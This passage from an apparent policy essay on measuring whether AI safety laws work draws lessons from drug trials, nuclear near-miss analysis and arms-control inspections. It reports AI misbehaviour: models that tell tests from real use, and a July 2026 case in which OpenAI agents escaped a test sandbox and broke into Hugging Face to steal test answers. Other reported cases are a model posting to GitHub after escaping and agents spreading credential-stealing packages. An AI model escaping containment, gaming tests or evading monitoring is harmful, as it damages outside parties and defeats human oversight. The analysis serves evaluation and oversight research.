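If a company would have acted the same way without the law, its high compliance score is no evidence of whether the law works. Arms-control scholars have the same difficulty with treaties whose members would have complied anyway. Evaluators can compare the company's behaviour before and after the law took effect, although the company may have improved earlier because it expected the law. The evidence is stronger if the company does something expensive that it had refused to do before the law required it, and much weaker if it only publishes a document it had already written.

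When a score affects a company's reputation or legal position, the company has a reason to raise it in the easiest way available. Gujarat's pollution auditors similarly reported many readings just under the legal limit. SaferAI publishes its reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 of its scores, which a company could use to improve its practices or just to raise its grade by adding sentences to its framework. Evaluators can test for this by keeping some indicators secret until after they have scored them. If a company improves on the published indicators but not on similar secret ones, it has probably tailored its work to the published indicators without improving its practices more broadly.

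Models can distort test results even when their developers are honest. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A developer could run every test that a law requires, report the results truthfully, and still be wrong about how its model will behave.

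### When behaviour can stand in for harm

A real improvement in behaviour may not reduce harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats, a surrogate outcome for deaths, saved lives. It enrolled patients whose extra beats had already fallen sharply on the drugs, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

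Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

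The statistician Ross Prentice had set out in 1989 what a surrogate must do to replace the real outcome. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The hardest condition, often called the Prentice criterion, is that the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

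Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing whether the patient took the drug should not change our estimate of their risk of death. CAST's drugs failed this condition because they raised the risk of death even in patients whose extra beats they had suppressed.

A framework score probably doesn't meet the criterion, because that would require two developers with the same score to be equally dangerous, whether or not a law applied to them. A law might make a developer so confident in its paperwork that it released a riskier model, which would raise the danger without lowering the score. It might also reduce danger in ways the score doesn't measure, for example by protecting an employee who reports a hidden flaw. So neither a better score nor an unchanged one proves whether a law reduced risk.

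A single surrogate rarely captures every way in which a treatment works, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed combining several in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Their method has three steps:

1. Take past data that include both the early measurements and the final outcome, and use them to work out what final outcome each combination of early measurements predicts.
2. Measure the same early results in a new study, for people who received the treatment and people who didn't, and convert each person's results into a predicted final outcome.
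3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

They tested this on a job-training experiment in California. Using employment rates from the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years. But the method requires that the treatment affect the final result only through the early measurements, taken together, and that the link between early and final results be the same in the new study as in the past data.

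Evaluators of AI rules can't complete the first step for catastrophes. They would need to score the behaviour of many developers and count the catastrophes that followed, but there are few frontier developers and no long record of catastrophes. Even if such data existed, the link between behaviour and catastrophes might not hold for much more capable models.

Using less serious incidents as the outcome would provide more data, but the result could be badly misleading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They rank first, second and fourth of the nine companies in the July index, so a simple comparison would suggest that better safety practices cause more break-ins. More likely, companies with good scores are more open about their failures, and more capable models are better at breaking out. To find the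 real link between behaviour and harm, researchers would need incident records that don't depend on each company's willingness to disclose.

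## Incidents and near misses

The American nuclear industry has incident records that depend less on each company's willingness to disclose. Meltdowns are too rare to count, but smaller failures happen every year, such as a pump that doesn't start or a backup generator that breaks down. Such a failure is a precursor, or near miss, if it would have led to a serious accident if other safeguards had also failed. Plant owners must report many of these failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose inspectors also find some. The NRC then estimates how close each one came to a meltdown.

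Precursors are useful because they are much more common than catastrophes. Detecting a halving of a 1% yearly risk would take about 4,700 years of data on each side of a rule. Suppose instead that one precursor in a thousand turns into a catastrophe. A 1% yearly risk then means ten precursors a year, and an evaluator could detect a fall from ten to five within about five years on each side:

years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 + 5) / (10 − 5)² ≈ 4.7

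Counting precursors instead of catastrophes saves time only by assuming that the chance of a precursor becoming a catastrophe stays the same. If a rule halved the number of precursors but doubled that chance for each one that remained, the risk of catastrophe would not change.

### How the NRC measures a near miss

In 1978 a review committee urged the NRC to use more operating data when assessing risk. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed in 1979, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method:

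1. A contractor reads the owners' reports and looks for warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or a failure in the emergency cooling system. It discards about 85% of the reports because they have none.
2. An NRC analyst checks the rest, often with a quick calculation that makes pessimistic assumptions. If the risk is tiny even then, the analyst goes no further.
3. For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match what happened. Equipment that failed in reality also fails in the model, while the other safeguards keep their usual chances of working.
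4. The model gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage, meaning that the reactor's fuel overheated and began to break down. If a fault was present but nothing set off an emergency, the analyst calculates how much it raised that probability while it lasted.

An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Owners filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The contractor discarded 141 of them, and nine of the other 24 were precursors. The NRC counted a tenth precursor from an inspection finding that the owner had not reported.

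### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* explains that cooling water had seeped through cracks and left behind boric acid, which ate away the metal. Over an area of about 16 square inches, only the lid's stainless steel lining still held in the cooling water, but the lining didn't break and there was no accident.

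Later that year the owner, FirstEnergy, found two more faults. After a leak, the emergency system would have had to collect water from the building's floor and pump it back through the reactor. Debris could have blocked the intake and could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates the danger from all three faults during the year before workers found the hole. The likeliest route to core damage had three steps:

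0.03 (a large leak) × 0.2 (debris blocks the intake) × 0.8 (operators can't restore the flow) = 0.0048

Other routes to core damage bring the total probability to about 0.006, or 1 in 170. The plant's normal yearly risk was about 1 in 16,000, so the faults together made core damage about a hundred times as likely.

A regulator that assessed the three faults one at a time would have missed most of the risk. In the NRC's separate calculations, the damaged lid alone added about 0.0006, and the other two faults added only a few millionths each. Together, the three added ten times the sum of their separate risks, because the lid made a leak likely and the other faults would have stopped the plant from coping with one.

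These figures are much less certain than a count of broken pumps. The 0.03 estimate depends on experts' judgments of how fast the hole had grown. Older risk models put the chance of a blocked intake at 0.00005, and the NRC replaced that with a figure 4,000 times as high. Other reasonable assumptions give totals from 0.002 to about 0.03. The classification is more reliable than the number, because even the lowest total makes Davis-Besse a significant precursor.

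### Fifty years of precursors

The NRC's list of significant precursors has 40 from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since, at Davis-Besse. It excludes Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged. If the rate of precursors had been the same in the 1970s and 1980s, the chance of 12 or fewer of the two decades' 52 precursors falling in the 1980s would be about 1 in 16,000. Counting accidents like Three Mile Island instead gives one in the 1970s and none in the 1980s, which is almost no evidence that the accident rate changed.

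As with Australia's mass shootings, the evidence is strong that the rate fell but weaker on why. The NRC credits both its own measures and the owners', but the list can't separate their effects or rule out that new plants simply got over their early problems. The NRC also changed its methods. The simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some of the early risks. But it also used to ignore many failures in which a backup still worked. Some of those would count as precursors today, so the early totals for precursors of all sizes are probably too low.

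There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period, but the overall rate showed no significant trend within the decade. The NRC takes this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. A flat record can't show by itself that the oversight worked, because it would look the same if owners had kept their plants equally safe without it.

In the 1990s the NRC set itself a target of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999). By that standard 2002 was a success, because Davis-Besse was the only significant precursor that year.

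#### Selling the plants

Comparing nuclear plants can help separate causes. After states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would cut corners on safety, and others expected them to manage the reactors better.

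Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to test whether safety changed at reactors that were sold, compared with those that were not. No reactor in either group melted down, so Hausman used several other measures of safety, including accident precursors and enforcement records. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity. Hausman's shorter summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. One possible reason for an improvement is that an owner that sells power on the market loses money when an incident shuts down the plant.

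The study is good evidence that safety did not collapse after the reactors were sold. It is weaker evidence that the sales improved safety, because the reactors that were sold may have differed from the rest, and enforcement records partly depend on how closely inspectors look. Although the sales were not a safety rule, the same method would work for a rule that covered only some plants.

### Whether small failures predict large ones

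Counting precursors could mislead evaluators if minor and major accidents have different causes. A refinery could halve the number of workers who slip on its stairs without making an explosion any less likely. If an AI law led developers to prevent many small data leaks, the number of incidents would fall, but the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon might stay the same.

The NRC's method partly addresses this objection, because an event counts only if the model connects it to core damage, and the NRC can weight each event by its danger. But weighting brings back some of the problem of small numbers. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total precursor risk, so an evaluator who weights events by danger is relying mainly on those two. Counting all 74 equally gives a decent sample, but it consists mostly of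 minor events.

The method can also miss dangers that aren't in the model. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017, and most of the models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to assess separately. Nuclear engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways frontier AI can fail, let alone tested failure rates for each safeguard.

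### Lucky escapes

People often take a near miss as evidence that they are safe. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people rated a manager whose project had narrowly escaped failure about the same as one whose project had simply succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses also tended to take more risk than people who didn't.

This makes some sense, because a near miss shows that one safeguard failed and another held. But a few near misses are weak evidence of how reliable the last safeguard is. By the same calculation as for quiet years, ten near misses without an accident are still consistent with a chance as high as 26% that the next one will end in an accident.

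Something similar may have happened at Davis-Besse, where the crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years. A nuclear expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that by 1998 the boric acid crystals on the vessel were so thick that workers couldn't see the metal. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC accused FirstEnergy of believing that this kind of cracking "can't happen" at its plant. Each year without a leak large enough to cause an emergency may have made that belief easier to hold, though complacency can have other causes.

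Evaluators should record how many safeguards failed and what stopped the accident, as well as how much harm there was. An event that ended well only by luck should count against a rule almost as much as one that ended badly.

### More danger or more reporting

The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that gets reported. A rule that requires reporting is meant to raise that share, so the recorded number can rise even as the danger falls. In this invented example, the rule cuts incidents by 40%, but the official record shows a 50% increase:

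| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Share that developers report | 20% | 50% |
| Incidents that developers report | 20 | 30 |
| Incidents that outsiders find | 20 | 12 |
| Incidents on both lists | 4 | 6 |

The 30 reports after the rule can't reveal the true number by themselves. They could be half of 60 incidents or a tenth of 300. A second list, such as one kept by victims and security firms, makes it possible to estimate the total. After the rule, developers reported six of the 12 incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported half of the incidents that outsiders missed, their 30 reports are half of the total:

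total = 30 × 12 / 6 = 60

The same calculation for the period before the rule gives 20 × 20 / 4 = 100. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It requires that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Large break-ins are probably easier for everyone to notice, which would make the lists overlap too much and the estimated total too low.

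Evaluators have other ways to tell a rise in danger from a rise in reporting. Serious incidents are hard to hide, so if minor reports multiply while serious ones hold steady, the likelier explanation is better reporting. Inspectors can also search a random sample of company logs and see how many of the incidents they find were reported. Because AI use is growing quickly, it makes sense to divide the number of incidents by the amount of activity, such as the hours AI agents work.

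Recent incident figures are less reliable than older ones because reports can arrive late. The NRC has decades of practice, yet in a 2026 report it added a hospital event from fiscal year 2023 that its staff had overlooked until July 2025. A fall in last year's AI incidents might similarly disappear once the record is complete.

Without agreed tests, a law's supporters can attribute a rise in reported incidents to better reporting and a fall to greater safety, while opponents can call a rise a failure and a fall a cover-up. Evaluators can prevent this by stating in advance which pattern would count against the law, such as a rise in serious incidents found by outsiders, after adjusting for growth in AI use and capability.

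### What AI incident databases omit

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection and had more than 2,000 reports by 2024. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the database covers only tangible harm from AI systems already in use. It leaves out near misses and vulnerabilities, and has comparatively little on catastrophic risks. It is therefore useful for studying common harms, but it has few of the events that someone evaluating laws meant to prevent catastrophes would most want to count.

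Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses and dangerous abilities to governments, independent experts and one another. A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to report, though the most secretive developer may also value its rivals' information least.

### What the law requires companies to report

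Frontier developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
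- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

Legislators narrowed some of these to cases of actual harm before passing the bill. New York and Illinois use the same definition. An incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

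Three of the four categories exclude near misses because they require that somebody has already come to harm. Tracking them therefore runs into the problem that precursors are supposed to solve, which is that harms are rare and delayed. The state's first yearly summary, due in January 2027, might list no incidents, and we would learn almost nothing about the risk from that.

The EU's AI Act also focuses on harm. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products and never adapted it to the models behind them. "Property"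 seems to mean physical objects, so the definition would exclude many cyberattacks. The European Commission says in non-binding guidelines that it also expects reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, but it's unclear whether near misses count.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and was running the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 copies of the models, working as agents, found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

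California's Office of Emergency Services considered the break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The office has reasonable grounds for its position. Large numbers of minor reports could make the important ones hard to find. The NRC can screen out 85% of its reports because it has specialists and detailed plant models, and a general emergency agency is unlikely to have the equivalent for AI. Developers might also test their models less thoroughly if they had to report every surprising result to the state.

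Arnold and Llerena (2026) make the strongest criticism in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law and AI. They argue that if companies report only mass deaths or enormous damage, the government will learn nothing it didn't already know. They also think the break-in is less clearly outside the law's scope than the office suggests. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. It would be harder to establish that the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. They point out that a company may not know that without an investigation, which a report is meant to start.

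They are right on the main question, at least for anyone who wants to evaluate the law. The break-in is the kind of event that the NRC's method is meant to capture, because several safeguards failed and an outside company's defences limited the damage. If the state's records leave out such events, researchers will have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

#### How close it came

Nobody can yet calculate how likely the break-in was to become a catastrophe. An analyst would need to know which safeguards failed, which ones held and how easily those could have failed. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated for OpenAI, but they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. One expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, which is a 1,000-fold difference. The NRC's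 estimates for Davis-Besse differed by a factor of about 15.

The limited harm is weak evidence that such events are safe. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Agents with a more destructive aim might have done far more damage with the same access, and so might agents that broke into a company with weaker defences.

#### A burst of disclosures

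In July KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping their controls, and warned that other companies might have had escapes they didn't disclose. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days of OpenAI's. Older incidents then came to light, including one in May in which OpenAI's agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

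Anyone counting incidents by disclosure date would see a sudden jump in July 2026. Some of it may reflect more capable models, but companies had also started looking harder for incidents and had less to lose by disclosing them after another company had done so. Counting incidents by the date they happened avoids part of the problem, but it still misses those that remain secret or that a company never noticed.

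Reporting was incomplete in Europe too. According to LawAI, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about the incident in May, perhaps partly because the rules are unclear. The number of reports is therefore not a reliable measure of how many incidents occurred.

#### Changing the threshold

California may soon change its definition. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend one that covers loss of control, including incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI wants developers to report certain events whether or not they cause harm, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. LawAI also wants developers to be required to report near misses and maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents. OpenAI has asked for the law to cover models still in training or testing, but only for conduct that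 could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information.

The two proposals would produce different records. The day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI revealed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. LawAI's version would cover that escape, but OpenAI's probably wouldn't unless the model could also have exposed confidential information. LawAI's version would give evaluators more precursors to count. It would also leave companies less room to decide what qualifies, because most of its categories are observable events.

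Any broader definition will increase the number of reported incidents, even if the models are no more dangerous. California could keep the figures comparable by publishing them under both the old and new definitions for several years. It could also require developers to search their existing logs for earlier events that fit the new definition, which would give evaluators a rough base rate from before the change. The state's reporting website already accepts reports from the public, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains, and those reports could serve as the second list for a capture-recapture estimate. But researchers would need to know how many incidents appear on both lists, and SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish that number.

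## What arms-control history shows about treaties and verification

Arms control is the longest record of people judging agreements meant to prevent rare disasters. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so analysts can't judge a treaty by counting nuclear attacks. They have to rely on inspections, intelligence and what states visibly do. Governments that break treaties actively hide the evidence, whereas AI companies may just leave incidents out of the record. But occasionally a defector, a war or a change of government reveals what a state was really doing, and analysts can check whether their earlier judgments were right.

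### Would the members have complied anyway?

States mostly keep the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s many scholars took this as a sign that treaties work and rarely need enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that high compliance may only mean that a treaty required little. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. States comply fully with a shallow treaty even without inspectors or penalties. The 1971 Seabed Treaty, for example, bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where neither superpower had serious plans to put any.

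A demanding treaty gives each member something to gain by cheating, so it needs penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that states unwilling to enforce such a treaty settle for one that requires little of them. If so, the good compliance record of existing treaties is poor evidence of whether a demanding one could survive without enforcement. The same doubt applies to the state AI laws, since the modest bills passed and the demanding ones failed.

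Even a demanding treaty may attract mainly states that would have behaved well without it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which states promise not to restrict payments for things like imports. Beth Simmons had earlier found that states that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. After allowing for unmeasured factors that might affect both the decision to sign and later behaviour, Von Stein concluded that the commitment itself made little difference.

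Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agree that selection is a problem but argue that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, just as a selective university can admit able students and still teach them something. They also object to von Stein's statistical method because it makes strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed and may not approach the right answer even as the sample grows. When they compared states that were similar before signing, they still found that the treaty had an effect.

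Simmons and Hopkins are right that evidence that a treaty screens states isn't evidence that it fails to constrain them. But their comparison can match states only on characteristics that researchers have measured. Payment restrictions are also public, so both sides of the debate knew which states had complied, whereas researchers studying secret weapons programmes often don't.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

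The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, but only nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no state has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the NPT and its inspections.

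Kennedy's warning is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. It may have been too pessimistic, and American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build their own weapons. The absence of bombs among the treaty's members is weaker evidence than it seems, because a state that decides to build one can leave first, as North Korea did in 2003.

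Comparing members with non-members can badly exaggerate a treaty's effect. Suppose that ten of 100 states want nuclear weapons and that a treaty changes nobody's behaviour. If 85 of the 90 states that don't want the weapons join, but only two of the ten that do, about 2% of members will pursue them, compared with 62% of non-members.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method:

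1. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, given its measurable characteristics.
2. They matched cases that looked alike on this estimate and other variables, except that one country had joined and the other hadn't.
3. They compared how often members and non-members in the matched sample pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% for members, so membership appears to reduce that chance by about five-sixths. Of 13 earlier studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

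Matching can't adjust for a leader's private wish for a bomb, and leaders who have one usually conceal it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still make the treaty look much more effective than it was. There are also few nuclear programmes, and historians disagree about when some began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but for these reasons suspects that nobody may ever be able to isolate the treaty's effect.

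Nearly all the useful comparisons between members and non-members come from the decades before 2003, because since then almost the only states outside the treaty have been India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, all of them nuclear powers. If the treaty made nuclear weapons less acceptable everywhere, it restrained non-members too, and the comparison would understate its effect. The study is fairly good evidence that the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the five-sixths figure could be far too high or somewhat too low.

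### Treaties in other fields

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review of 224 studies of treaty effects. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security, the review found no measurable effect overall. In those fields, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to do better, but those with complaint, oversight or transparency mechanisms did not.

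If the same pattern holds for AI, that is bad news for a law like SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. Downs and colleagues would expect the result on enforcement. But negotiators don't choose these mechanisms at random. If they add oversight mainly where they expect cheating, oversight will look useless even if it helps, just as workplace inspections look harmful when inspectors go mostly where accidents have happened.

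The summary's title is also too strong. As with the costs and benefits of AI rules, effects on everyday trade are much easier to detect than effects on events that happen once in decades. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may lack a measured effect only because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. Before reading a null result as failure, an evaluator should ask how likely the study was to detect a real effect.

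### When finding nothing is evidence

Inspectors who search a country and find nothing should ask the same question. Let d be the chance that an inspection would detect a violation if there were one, and assume that inspectors never report a violation that doesn't exist. The likelihood ratio in favour of compliance is then:

P(nothing found | compliance) / P(nothing found | violation) = 1 / (1 − d)

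Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is secretly building a weapon. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding such a programme and found nothing, the ratio is 10, and the analyst's estimate should fall to 9%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

Suppose there is an estimated 50% chance that a country is violating a treaty, and inspectors find nothing. If they had only a 20% chance of detecting a violation, a clean report is 1.25 times as likely from a compliant country as from a violator, so the estimate should fall only to 44%. The same report should nearly settle the matter if the inspectors were very likely to detect a violation.

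Repeated inspections help if each is a fresh chance to find the violation. Ten independent inspections, each with a 20% chance of detecting a violation, have an 89% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the inspectors visit the same buildings every time and the weapons are somewhere else, ten visits are no more likely to find them than one.

The ratio can't fall below 1, because d can't be negative. An inspection with no chance of finding a violation leaves the analyst's estimate unchanged, and any better inspection that finds nothing should lower it. On these assumptions, finding nothing is never evidence of a violation.

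The hard part is estimating d, and here later disclosures help.

#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not require routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

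In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a weapons accident. Outside scientists couldn't visit, and some respected scientists found the meat explanation plausible. The truth came out only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Scientists then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

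The convention itself gave other members almost no chance of detecting the programme, so the lack of a proven violation throughout the 1980s was almost no evidence of compliance. Inspections might have helped less than hoped, because a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine plant. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts denied everything.

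The convention may have restrained other states despite one huge violation, but without inspections, nobody can say how many complied.

#### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and the treaty's inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The visits covered only the facilities that Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Inspectors had a good chance of noticing if declared nuclear fuel went missing, but almost no chance of finding a separate programme in the other buildings or elsewhere in the country. Their clean reports were therefore strong evidence that the declared fuel was still there, but almost no evidence that Iraq had no secret programme.

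After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council authorised the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site. The first team arrived in May. It found the declared fuel but no proof of secret work, because the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings, burned records and scattered debris to hide the evidence. The inspectors did notice that a site called Tarmiya had a huge electricity supply, which didn't fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there.

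Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left. Veterans of the American atomic bomb project studied pictures of the buildings at Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. A second team tracked the equipment to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues followed it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment.

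In July Iraq admitted to working on three ways of enriching uranium and to having almost 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it still denied working on a weapon and did not admit it until October. Inspectors were now more likely to detect secret work because they could go beyond the declared buildings, use intelligence and arrive by surprise. Even so, an analyst who had stopped after the first mission could have concluded that Iraq had no secret programme.

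The discovery led to a reform of the inspection system. According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, events in Iraq and North Korea had shown that the IAEA was not equipped to find undeclared nuclear work. The agency responded by developing the Additional Protocol, which requires states that join to give inspectors more information and wider access. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* dates it to May 1997 and notes that joining is voluntary. Voluntary membership brings back the selection problem, because the states with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out.

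#### Iraq in 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. For the next four years, the IAEA could only check once a year on the uranium it had sealed there, according to documents published by the Acronym Institute. A lack of new evidence from that period therefore meant very little.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with strong powers. In January 2003 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that their failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. By early March the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded on March 20. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that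 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991.

Rumsfeld would presumably also have treated the discovery of weapons as evidence that Iraq had them. But finding weapons and finding none can't both make it more likely that Iraq had them. If Iraq was good at hiding weapons, inspectors were unlikely to find them, so their reports were weak evidence that Iraq had none, but they still weren't evidence that it had some.

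Those who distrusted Iraq had good reasons to start with a high estimate of the chance that it had a secret weapons programme. Iraq had lied in 1991, and it released much more information about its programmes only after Hussein Kamel, a general who had run them, left the country in August 1995. Someone who began 90% sure that Iraq had a secret programme should have ended 47% sure if an inspection with a 90% chance of detecting it found nothing. If the inspection had only a 20% chance of detecting it, they should have ended 88% sure.

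The useful argument in early 2003 would have been about how likely inspectors were to find a weapons programme if Iraq had one, which depended on the type of weapon. Enriching uranium takes large plants and a lot of electricity, so inspectors with wide access had a good chance of finding a revived nuclear programme. A few tonnes of nerve agent or some vials of anthrax would have been much easier to hide. The inspections justified confidence that Iraq had no active nuclear programme, but less confidence that it had no chemical or biological weapons.

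#### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, dismantled them and joined the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the bombs' existence until March 1993. The inspectors then had to work out whether South Africa had kept back a bomb or some of the uranium.

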